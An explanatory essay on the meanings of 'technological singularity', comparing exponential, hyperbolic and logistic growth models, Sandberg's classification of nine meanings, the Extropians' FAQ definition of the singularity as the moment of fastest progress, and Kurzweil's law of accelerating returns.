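# The technological singularity as an inflection point of progress, and its relation to the transition to posthumanity

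## The word "singularity" and the three curves behind it

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history at which technology changes human life so fast, or so deeply, that the old patterns stop applying. Writers have discussed it since the 1950s without agreeing on what it is. Many mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than any person. Others mean the date beyond which nobody today can predict anything useful, or the change from human beings to posthumans. A less familiar definition, from the FAQ of the Extropians, is the moment when technological progress is fastest, after which it slows down. The Extropians were a movement that formed around the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They were transhumanists, meaning that they wanted people to use technology to outgrow their present biological limits.

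The word "singularity" was borrowed from mathematics, and the borrowing caused much of the confusion about it. A singularity in a formula, a very steep curve, and a peak in the speed of progress are different things, and simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish them.

### How the word came into use

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". Ulam wrote that progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers quote this as von Neumann's remark, but the wording is Ulam's. It is a single sentence, directly after one about von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in abstract science. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer,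 Ulam (1957) said that he had written the first draft in haste. The sentence mentions neither intelligent machines nor a date, so it can support almost any later definition. In complex analysis, a field both men knew well, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The obituary does not show whether Ulam meant this or just liked the phrase.

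The idea that prediction fails at certain points is older. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* finds it in the writing of the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who described "singular points". One example is a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible push decides which valley it falls into.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word the name of an event. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. The passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, compares the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence, judged that von Neumann had only "normal progress"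 in mind, and made superhuman intelligence the essence of the event.

The Extropians took up the idea on their email list, where the word took on more meanings. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) recalled a December 1996 thread called "Singularity-worship", so the argument was already under way by then. In July 1998, in *The Singularity*, the subscriber Bryan Moss (1998) asked for an explanation of the word and listed the uses he had heard: the date at which population growth seems to go infinite, artificial intelligence speeding up the making of better computers, a superintelligence emerging from a network such as the Internet, and the point beyond which nobody can predict.

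Two months later the economist Robin Hanson tried to bring some order to the discussion. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and the Extropians' list then held an open debate from 6 to 20 September (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). During the debate Hanson passed on a message in which Vinge observed that discussions of his work had usually spread to quite different topics (Hanson 1998, *Singularity: Vinge responds*).

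### Three kinds of growth

Let X be the level of technology, on any scale, and let X′ be how much X rises in a year. X′ is the speed of progress, or the slope of the curve on a graph of X against time. The three kinds of growth people associate with a singularity differ in how X′ depends on X.

**Exponential growth** has the equation X′ = rX, which means that X grows at a rate that is a fixed fraction r of its current size. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) thought that technological progress followed this pattern, with scientific knowledge doubling every 10 to 20 years. If X starts at 1 and r is 0.1 per year, X doubles every 6.9 years, reaching 148 in year 50 and about 22,000 in year 100. X is still finite at every date, however remote.

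An exponential curve also has no special point. Waiting 6.9 years changes the picture in the same way as doubling the vertical scale, so an observer at any date sees a flat past and a steep future. The position of the "knee" that people point to on such charts depends on the scale chosen for the vertical axis.

**Hyperbolic growth** has the equation X′ = aX². The percentage growth rate is aX, so it rises as X rises. With X = 1 and a = 0.02, growth begins at 2 percent a year. The solution is X = 50/(50 − t), where t is the number of years from the start. X reaches 2 in year 25, 4 in year 37.5 and 8 in year 43.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. In year 50 the formula divides by zero and X is infinite. A point like this, where a function no longer has a finite, well-defined value, is called a mathematical singularity.

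A singularity can also occur with exponents other than 2. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed these models in 2010 in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, which discusses the general equation X′ = gX^φ. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. That date depends on how far φ exceeds 1. Starting from X = 1 with g = 0.02, lowering φ from 2 to 1.1 moves the singularity from year 50 to year 500.

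Sandberg describes one mechanism for this kind of growth, which comes from the economist Michael Kremer. It assumes that technology determines how many people the world can feed, and that new technology appears faster when there are more people to invent it and more existing technology to build on. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted the history of world population well. Population has fallen away from that curve since about 1970, as it had to at some point, because the curve reaches an infinite number of people. Such a curve is the first meaning of "singularity" on Moss's list.

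Technology cannot follow a hyperbola to infinity either. *Re: Constraints on the "singularity"* (Sandberg 1997), posted to the Extropians' list, appeals to the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre, the limit is about 10⁴³ bits. Hyperbolic models can still be useful. Sandberg compares them to theories of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities. The infinity marks where the theory stops applying, but the theory may be accurate until close to that point. On this reading, a hyperbola that fits the past is evidence that the pattern of growth will change before a certain date, but not evidence of what the change will be.

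**Logistic growth** has the equation X′ = rX(1 − X/K), where K is a ceiling. While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As X nears K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows towards zero. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. If K = 100, r = 0.1 and X starts at 1, progress begins at about 0.1 units a year, peaks at 2.5 units a year near year 46, when X is 50, and falls back to 0.1 units a year by year 92, when X is 99. The peak rate occurs at the inflection point, where the curve stops bending upward and starts bending downward. On a logistic curve, this point is always at half the ceiling.

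| Year | Exponential (r = 0.1) | Hyperbolic (a = 0.02) | Logistic (r = 0.1, K = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 12.2 | 2 | 11.0 |
| 37.5 | 42.5 | 4 | 30.0 |
| 43.75 | 79.4 | 8 | 44.5 |
| 50 | 148 | infinite | 60.0 |
| 75 | 1,808 | no value | 94.8 |
| 100 | 22,026 | no value | 99.6 |

With these numbers, the hyperbola is the lowest of the three curves in year 43.75, six years before it goes to infinity, and it overtakes the exponential only about four months before the end. The exponential and logistic curves are so similar for the first 25 years that someone with imperfect data from that period could not tell which one the world was following.

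Only the hyperbola contains a mathematical singularity, since the other two formulas give a finite X for every date. The logistic curve is the only one with an inflection point, where progress is fastest before it slows. The slope of the exponential keeps rising forever, and the slope of the hyperbola keeps rising until the formula fails. Calling the inflection point "the singularity" is therefore accurate only in the everyday sense that there is just one such point, because the curve is smooth there.

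The opposite mistake, attributing a mathematical singularity to a model that has none, is more common. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, explains the name as the point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, and takes that function to describe progress. This is a fair account of the word, but it does not describe Kurzweil's model. Sandberg describes that model as giving exponential growth, or "double exponential" growth if computing resources also grow exponentially, and neither curve reaches infinity at any date.

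In September 1997 another subscriber objected that S-curves describe single inventions, and that an augmented intelligence could always start a new one. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Singularity: Generation gap*, answered that technological development as a whole probably forms a sigmoid too, because the laws of physics limit what anyone can do. He allowed that the ceiling is very high, and that culture and information might keep growing after technology levels off. Even information could in the long run grow only as the cube of time, since a civilisation cannot spread faster than light. In his later overview he gives a different reason for a ceiling, which is that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and these get harder to find as fewer remain. He writes the equation as X′ = r(K − X)X, which is the same curve with r rescaled, and K becomes the limit of what is knowable.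 Both reasons are conjectures about where a ceiling might come from, and neither includes an estimate of how close it is.

The shape also doesn't determine how dramatic the peak would be. The day after that post, Sandberg pointed out that the sigmoid has one singular moment, but the curve could be gently sloped or nearly vertical there. This follows from the equation, since the top speed is rK/4. With r = 1 instead of 0.1, the same rise from 1 to 99 takes about nine years instead of 92, and progress peaks at 25 units a year.

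The inflection-point definition requires "fastest" to mean the most units added per year. In percentage terms, growth on a logistic curve slows from the start. In the example, it falls from 9.9 percent a year at the beginning to 5 percent at the inflection point. Anyone who measures technology in doublings, as people commonly do with computers, would see no inflection point in the same history, only steadily slowing growth. The date of fastest progress therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, and there is no agreed scale for technology.

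### Posthumans and posthumanity

A posthuman is a being that is descended or developed from humans and has capacities far beyond those any present human can have. These might be intellectual or physical, such as a vastly longer life. The routes transhumanists usually discuss are changes to the body and brain, and "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer by copying the workings of its brain. Posthumanity is the condition of a world in which such beings are common or dominant, and the posthuman transition is the change from our world to that one.

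"Post-human" is also used more loosely for any era in which humans are no longer in charge. Vinge's "Post-Human era" would count even if its rulers were machines that had not developed from humans. Such machines would be superintelligences, minds that far exceed the best human minds, but not posthumans in the stricter sense.

People sometimes use "singularity" to mean this transition. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction includes "the transition to posthumanity" in its definition. *The Singularity*, an entry in the Transhuman Page on Sandberg's old website, gives the usual meaning as a future time when change is too fast to imagine from the present "and when humanity will become posthumanity". It also gives the definition from the Extropians' FAQ, the time of fastest progress. The usual meaning combines a claim about the speed of change and our ability to imagine it with a claim about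 what kind of beings will exist.

### Sandberg's three meanings, and then nine

Sandberg had distinguished these claims from one another by 1998. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the event "the Spike", reported this distinction in his contribution to Hanson's discussion.

- The Transcension: humans become something more than human, by augmentation or uploading, and the result is beyond our understanding.
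- The Inflexion Point: the great sigmoid of progress tips over and begins to slow.
- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon: a date after which people today can no longer predict or understand much of what happens.

Broderick noted that the Wall can look like the Transcension, but only because we cannot see past a certain date, and that does not mean anything godlike lies beyond it. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas because it tempts people to stop thinking.

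Of these three meanings, only the Inflexion Point is tied by definition to one curve, the logistic. The Transcension is a change in who inhabits the world, and the Wall is a limit on what present-day people can know, so either could occur on any of the three curves.

By 2010 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "singularity" and complained that the term had acquired "an unfortunately large number" of them. He labeled each meaning with a letter and named some of the people who used it.

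| | Meaning | What the singularity is | Holders Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with the economy and society changing too | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the making of still better technology | Flake |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
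| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human minds | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows prediction | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation, for example from humans to posthumans or artificial intelligences | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rising gains and rising instability, then a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
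| H | Inflexion point | Logistic growth passes from acceleration to deceleration | Extropians' FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any |

The Inflexion Point of 1998 is now H, and the Wall is E. The Transcension falls under F, but the fit is imperfect because F covers both humans becoming posthuman and machines replacing humans. For most people, that difference would matter more than anything else about the event.

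The singularity as an inflection point is definition H. The view that progress will keep accelerating without a peak is A, and its proponents usually see self-improving technology (B) as the cause. Infinite progress (I) is the extreme form of A and the only definition that requires the hyperbola's infinity. The singularity as a limit to prediction is E. The singularity as the arrival of superintelligence is D, and most people who hold this view expect an intelligence explosion (C) to follow or to be the cause. The posthuman transition is F. Sandberg also lists Teilhard under F, the Jesuit who coined the term "Omega Point" for a final state of consciousness or of the universe. Hardly anyone believes I, but Sandberg treats the physicist Frank Tipler's version of the Omega Point as a possible exception in a footnote.

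Some of the classifications are debatable. Vinge is listed under E, although he had written that superhumanity was the essence of the singularity, which is D. Sandberg acknowledges that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several meanings at once, and that writers often conflate things that are likely, but not certain, to happen in parallel.

Sandberg's simplest model shows how much the meanings can differ. In "linear takeover", which formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If humans are at 100 and machines start at 0 and gain 2 a year, the machines catch up in year 50 and then pass us. Sandberg classes this as D and F, yet progress continues at a constant speed, so the model contains no acceleration, inflection point or infinity.

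The inflection-point definition, H, is marginal among these meanings. Sandberg identifies three major groupings (accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence), and H is in none of them. A year later, *Models of a Singularity* (Sandberg, 2011) restated the nine meanings and kept H, but no longer listed the Extropians' FAQ as a source for it, leaving only Modis, a physicist who fits logistic curves to history.

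## The singularity as the moment of fastest progress

The inflection-point definition comes from a short answer in the Extropians' list of frequently asked questions, signed by Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey. Robert Munafo, who edited some of the answers, keeps a copy on a personal website under the title Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*. Eder and McCluskey argued as follows:

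1. Technological progress has been speeding up throughout human history.
2. The cause is a feedback loop. A new technology, such as agriculture, allows the population to grow. A larger population has "more brains at work", so the next technology comes sooner.
3. This growth will slow down as technology approaches fundamental limits, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects.
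4. So there will be a time when progress is fastest. It is singular "in the sense that it happens once in human history".

They knew that Vinge meant something else by the singularity. Their second paragraph describes his version as the time horizon beyond which we can say nothing useful about the future, and objects that such a horizon would move forward as we do. An advantage of defining the singularity as a peak in the speed of progress is that the peak has a fixed date, which people living before, during and after it would all agree on if they had good enough measurements.

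### When Eder and McCluskey wrote it

The answer is undated, and the clues around it point to different years. The FAQ's answer on uploading describes articles in issues 9 and 11 of *Extropy* as recent. A price list dated June 1996, posted to the Extropians' list that October in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, offers back issues up to number 16, so parts of the FAQ are probably much older than the price list. The answer to "When will the Singularity occur?" compares the brain with computers of 1998, but it also refers to chip speeds having levelled off at about 5 GHz, which must be a later addition. Munafo's initials are on that answer but not on the definition.

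In November 1996 a subscriber gave two meanings of "singularity" in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996), a literally infinite rate of progress and an event horizon. The post does not mention a peak. By September 1997 Sandberg was defending an S-curve for technology as a whole, and by 1998 he had included the Inflexion Point among his three meanings of the word. This definition therefore probably began to circulate in 1997 or 1998. The 1996 post is only weak evidence against an earlier date, because its writer may have left a meaning out.

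Dani Eder may have written the definition for another page first. Sandberg's Transhuman Page links to Eder's "What is the Singularity?", whose title is the same as the FAQ's question, and links separately to the FAQ's answer about timing.

In December 2000 Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Rebuilding the Extropy FAQ*, suggested questions for a new version of the FAQ. A year later Newstrom (2001), in *ExI*, announced version 0.7 of its successor, the Transhumanist FAQ.

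### More people, more inventions

The feedback loop in the second step is Kremer's population model in words. If it had operated at full strength throughout history, the percentage growth rate of population should have kept rising. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, examined estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential, and a hyperbola describes it only from about 1700. The loop therefore describes recent centuries much better than it describes "human history". The first step still holds in a weaker sense for the early period, because exponential growth also adds more people each year than the year before.

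Since about 1970 the loop has been failing because people are having fewer children, even though technology still allows the population to grow. In his contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion, Sandberg explained that parents who have pensions and expect their children to survive don't need large families to support them in old age. Population growth slowed for these social reasons long before any fundamental limit, such as the speed of light, came into play.

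There are two ways to repair the argument. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whose view Sandberg summarises in his overview, compares the change to a shift between two reproductive strategies in biology, from many offspring with little care to few offspring with a lot. Each child now receives more education and contributes more later, so technology can go on accelerating while the number of people levels off. The other repair is in the FAQ itself, where Eder and McCluskey's answer about timing replaces the number of people with the total "brain-power" of humans and computers. The loop can then continue for as long as people or machines can build more computers.

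Both repairs assume that more brainpower goes on producing faster growth. The political scientist Rein Taagepera wrote a model in 1979 in which it eventually stops doing so. In this model, technology T depends on population P according to

T′ = h[P/(U + P)]^m T,

where U is a characteristic population size and h and m are constants. Take m = 1. When P is one ninth of U, technology grows at a tenth of its maximum rate h. When P equals U, it grows at half that rate, and when P is nine times U, at nine tenths. After that, even a tenfold increase in population makes almost no difference. Technology then grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. Growth has stopped speeding up in percentage terms, but the amount of technology added each year continues to rise, so there is no peak of the kind the FAQ describes.

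Taagepera also included nonrenewable resources in the model. If they run out before the other terms dominate, population levels off and probably declines. Such a society could pass its peak of invention for lack of an ordinary raw material, while still very far from the limits of physics.

### What the limits of physics rule out

The speed of light limits how much of space a civilisation can use. After t years, ships or signals that started from one place can have reached at most a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light. The sphere's volume is (4/3)πc³t³, so the reachable supply of matter and energy can grow only as the cube of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000, the volume grows eightfold, while a quantity growing at 2 percent a year would become about 400 million times larger. Exponential growth in the use of materials must therefore end, even for a civilisation that colonises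 space.

There need not be a time of fastest progress. A quantity proportional to t³ has a slope proportional to t², which rises forever, so its curve has no inflection point. Its percentage growth rate, 3/t, does fall, from 3 percent in year 100 to 0.3 percent in year 1,000.

Suppose that a civilisation's resources grow at 2 percent a year until year 1,500, when the light-speed limit allows only 0.2 percent. The yearly additions fall to a tenth of what they were, then rise with the square of time and pass the old record around year 4,740. People living just after the drop could reasonably but wrongly think that the peak was behind them. The speed of light by itself guarantees a peak in percentage growth, but yearly additions reach a lasting peak only if there is also a ceiling on resources, such as a finite amount of matter within reach.

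In February 2001 Damien Broderick asked what time lags might slow a runaway singularity like the one in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, where almost everyone vanishes overnight. The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross (2001), in *Re: That swell spike*, answered that the speed of light would impose one. A mind spread over the inner solar system would have to wait minutes for messages from its own distant parts. Such delays affect how steep the S-curve can be, which is separate from how high it can go.

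Planck's constant matters because of the Bekenstein bound, the limit on stored information that Sandberg brought up on the list in 1997. A system of radius R and total energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Both of the constants that Eder and McCluskey named are in this formula. If ħ were zero, or if c were infinite for a given mass (whose energy is mc²), there would be no limit.

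The limit is very high, however. The capacity of a kilogram of equipment that stores one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) could double about a hundred times before reaching the roughly 10⁴³ bits that the formula allows within a radius of one metre. That would take two centuries if capacity doubled every two years, the pace Eder and McCluskey assumed for computers' value for money. The bound also depends on a region's size and energy, so a civilisation that keeps expanding keeps raising its limit. Sandberg concludes that such limits at most rule out infinite storage.

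He also argues that machines and buildings need matter, but that it is less obvious that knowledge, culture or "pure value" has an upper limit, or that resources constrain it as strongly. A better poem doesn't need more atoms than a worse one of the same length. If "progress" includes such improvements, the third step of the FAQ's argument covers only part of it.

In Sandberg's logistic model, even knowledge has a limit. The universe contains K useful facts, and known facts help people find others until few remain. If so, he thinks "singularity" would probably mean a historically very brief transition from no technology to nearly all possible technology. If knowledge initially grew by 10 percent a year, as in the earlier example, people would make the middle 80 percent of all discoveries in 44 years, compared with 440 years at an initial rate of 1 percent.

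Nobody knows K, and it could be enormous even if the laws of physics are few. The physicist Michael Nielsen gave an example in the 1998 discussion. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. Their proof was short and used only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. A complete list of natural laws would therefore still leave a great deal to discover.

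### A peak without a date

Suppose the third step is right and there is a ceiling. If progress is speeding up today and will one day be permanently slower than it is now, its speed must reach a maximum in between. This part of the argument is sound, but it establishes less than the word "singularity" suggests. Progress could reach its top speed and stay there for centuries, so that there would be no single time of fastest progress. It could peak, collapse in a war and later reach a higher peak, and people at the first peak could not know that a second was coming. Or humanity could die out while progress was still accelerating, in which case progress would be fastest at the very end and there would be no inflection point.

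"Happens once" is also a weak condition. Railway building had a fastest year too, and that year happened once.

Above all, the argument does not establish when the inflection point occurs. On a logistic curve, its date is ln((K − X₀)/X₀)/r, where X₀ is the starting level, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. Because K appears inside a logarithm, only a huge change in the ceiling moves the date substantially, but our uncertainty about the ceiling spans many orders of magnitude. The table uses X₀ = 1 and r = 0.1, as in the earlier example.

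| Ceiling K | Level in year 25 | Year of fastest progress | Top speed, units per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0 | 46 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.17 | 92 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.18 | 138 | 25,000 |
| 10⁴³ | 12.18 | 990 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ |

An observer in year 25 would need data accurate to about 0.1% to tell the second curve from the third, although one peaks 46 years later than the other and a hundred times higher. No measure of technology is nearly that accurate. The third and fourth curves are even closer up to that point, although their peaks are more than 800 years apart. An observer who knows only the history up to year 25 and that a ceiling exists cannot tell which of these curves progress is following.

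Eder and McCluskey gave 2035 as the most common guess for the "near edge" of the singularity, but the calculation behind it concerns a different event from the one they had defined. They estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second. A 300 MHz chip of 1998 handled 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits a second. An employer could buy about a hundred computers for the cost of hiring one engineer, so the brain delivered about 50,000 times as much processing for the same money. Computers were doubling in value for money every two years, so sixteen doublings would close the gap by 2030, 32 years later. Eder and McCluskey expected the total of human and computer brainpower to begin to jump upward at that point.

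Growth becomes steeper at the beginning of a jump and peaks when it stops becoming steeper. Eder and McCluskey would have needed an estimate of the ceiling to date that peak, but they did not give one. Others had also already arrived at the date they used. In an exchange on the list, Yudkowsky recalled that in about 1980 the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-equivalent artificial intelligence for 2035, while Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, remarked that for him the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years in the future.

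### What "fastest" measures

The greatest difficulty with the definition is that progress can be fastest at two different times in the same history, depending on how its speed is measured. Eder and McCluskey wrote first of an "accelerating rate of technological progress", then of a "growth rate" that will slow down, and then of the time when progress is "most rapid". These phrases are interchangeable in ordinary speech, but in a formula the speed of progress could be either X′, the amount added each year, or X′/X, the percentage growth rate.

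If the percentage growth of technology has really risen over the centuries, as it does in Kremer's model, history up to now has not followed a plain logistic curve, on which that rate only falls. It needs a curve that starts out faster than exponential and still levels off. The simplest way to get one is to add a ceiling to the general growth equation from Sandberg's overview:

X′ = gX^φ(1 − X/K).

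With φ = 1 this is the logistic curve. With φ above 1 the percentage rate first rises and then falls. It is highest when X = K(φ − 1)/φ, and the yearly additions are highest when X = Kφ/(φ + 1). The second level is always higher, so the yearly additions always peak after the percentage rate does. The following dates are for X = 1 at the start, g = 0.02 and K = 100, so all three histories begin with growth of about 2 percent a year.

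| φ | Percentage growth is highest | Yearly additions are highest | Time between the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain logistic) | Year 0 | Year 230 | 230 years |
| 1.1 | Year 103 | Year 190 | 87 years |
| 2 | Year 51.3 | Year 51.9 | 7 months |

In the middle row, the two peaks are about three generations apart. In year 150, an economist who measures progress by growth rate would say that the singularity happened half a century ago, while an engineer who counts new inventions would say that it is still 40 years away. They could agree on every fact about the world and both be using the FAQ's definition correctly.

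In the bottom row, the disagreement hardly matters because explosive growth puts both peaks within the same short crisis. The definition is therefore clearest for a sudden and violent upheaval, which is what Vinge's readers have in mind, and vaguest for a gentle transition.

The year of fastest progress also depends on which quantity X is. Suppose that technology follows the logistic curve that rises fastest in year 46. Someone who measures technology by its square, perhaps because the value of a network rises roughly with the square of its users, would find the greatest yearly increase in year 53, even though the history is the same.

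The FAQ uses several scales to measure progress. Its definition of the singularity is about technologies and population, while its answer on timing begins with computing power for a given price and ends with important events. The method for events is to score every discovery and advance in history, keep those above some cut-off, and see how they are spread over time. The FAQ says the best-fitting curve is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the near future. It adds that this could be a selection effect. One could easily arise, since we remember and record recent events better than ancient ones. The hyperbola is also a different kind of curve from the one the FAQ uses to define the singularity.

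Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, thought that people keep changing the measure of progress. They first watched the population explosion until population growth slowed, and then plotted energy consumption until it slowed too. After that they turned to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He suggested that we always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because the most exciting trends are there, and that all of history then looks like preparation for that one quantity.

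Vinge accepted this as a general tendency but saw a reason to treat computing differently, because it might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence and population or energy use would not do so as directly. This is a good reason to watch computers, but it does not help the FAQ's definition. Vinge's reason selects a measure of progress by what it will lead to, and the FAQ's definition does not say that fast progress must lead to anything in particular.

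### McCluskey's proposal for a new name

McCluskey, who had signed the definition, was unhappy with the word "singularity". In his comment for Hanson's discussion, he granted that talk of a singularity helped jolt ordinary people out of expecting the future to continue in a straight line and got them to expect an S-shape. But he thought the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with "more apocalyptic tendencies" to replace the S-shape with a square wave, a graph that jumps straight from a low level to a high one, and that this discouraged realistic thinking. He hoped it was not too late for a name "less prone to produce silly interpretations", and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

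Vinge agreed with the complaint. He replied that the word's greatest weakness was probably its implication that something becomes infinite, which he had certainly not meant. He liked "the transcendence", but thought its greatest weakness might be that people sometimes associate the word with religious transformations.

The S-shape and the square wave are less different than McCluskey's remark suggests, since a logistic curve with a high enough growth rate r is almost a square wave. Whether the change takes a century or a weekend depends on facts such as how long it takes to run experiments and build factories, not on the name chosen for it.

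If McCluskey's new names had been adopted, the moment of fastest progress would also have shared a name with the posthuman transition. To transcend is to go beyond what one is, and Sandberg was using "the Transcension" at the time for humans becoming something more than human.

### What the definition leaves out

Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, found that careful accounts of the singularity have superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity in common. By that standard, the FAQ's definition hardly describes a singularity, because it includes only acceleration. Its feedback loop would work with farmers and blacksmiths, so it doesn't need superintelligence, and its curve can be smooth everywhere, with no discontinuity.

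Others who used the word would have agreed. Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list in March 2002 that the singularity is, "by definition", artificial intelligence and the amplification of human intelligence. Five months before he announced the new Transhumanist FAQ in December 2001, Harvey Newstrom asked the list whether anyone remembered the word's original meaning. In *What is the singularity?* (2001), he recalled it as a growth curve that becomes almost vertical, with nothing predictable beyond it. He did not mention a peak or a slowdown, which suggests that the old FAQ's definition had made little impression even on the people who looked after its successor.

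The definition also doesn't require the future to become unpredictable, and Eder and McCluskey presented the prediction horizon as Vinge's idea, not their own. They did agree with Vinge that a singularity need not involve infinity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for a talk, Vinge again explained a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The FAQ's peak is also finite, but no regularity need be lost there.

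The FAQ covers posthumans in a separate answer, which Munafo based on an outline by Max More, one of the founders of *Extropy*. It describes them as future life forms that will have evolved from present-day humans, with enhanced physical, mental or other abilities, and does not mention the singularity. The answer on the singularity mentions beings beyond the human level only where Eder and McCluskey retell Vinge's novel, in which mankind disappears, apparently having moved on to "a more sophisticated level of existence".

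## The singularity as acceleration without a nearby peak

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, agrees with Eder and McCluskey that growth must end somewhere. But he thinks the limit is so high that technology will transform human life long before anyone gets near it. He therefore uses "singularity" for the period of rapid growth, and sees little practical interest in the point where growth begins to slow.

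### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a feedback loop like the FAQ's, but with tools in place of people. Each stage of technology provides the tools to build the next, which therefore comes sooner. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it. Kurzweil thinks this second loop makes the growth rate increase.

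Critics reply that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until the food is gone. Kurzweil accepts this for any single method of doing something, which he calls a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. When the curve flattens, engineers switch to a paradigm with a higher ceiling, so the curve along the tops of the successive S-curves, called the envelope, keeps rising.

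Kurzweil's main example is computing, which has passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

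The best evidence for Kurzweil's view is that the trend survived the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, whose limits have little in common, and three other changes as well. But nothing guarantees that the next S-curve will be in the same quantity. The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* gives the example of dinosaurs, which grew larger until they disappeared. Evolution then went in other directions instead of simply resuming the growth in size. On this view, Kurzweil has joined many local exponentials, each with limits, into one.

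Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so that the next 25 years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate, and the whole twenty-first century about 20,000 years of it. These figures follow if every year in a decade is counted at the rate reached at the decade's end, since ten years at double the 2001 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. If the rate instead rises continuously, doubling every ten years, a century of progress takes 30 years, and the twenty-first century contains about 14,800 years of progress.

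### Kurzweil's equations

The model behind the law has two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, set out two assumptions about them:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
- Knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power: W′ = c₂V.

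Putting the first into the second gives W′ = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount of money people spend on computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially at some rate k. Knowledge now grows according to W′ = c₁c₂NV/c₁, or more simply W′ = aeᵏᵗW, where a is the growth rate at the start. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(a/k)(eᵏᵗ − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. With a = 0.1 and k = 0.03, knowledge doubles every 6.9 years at first and every 1.5 years by year 50. Over those 50 years it multiplies by about 110,000, compared with 148 if spending had stayed constant. The formula printed in Kurzweil's essay contains a mistake. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The equations themselves and the formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data both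 give the faster curve.

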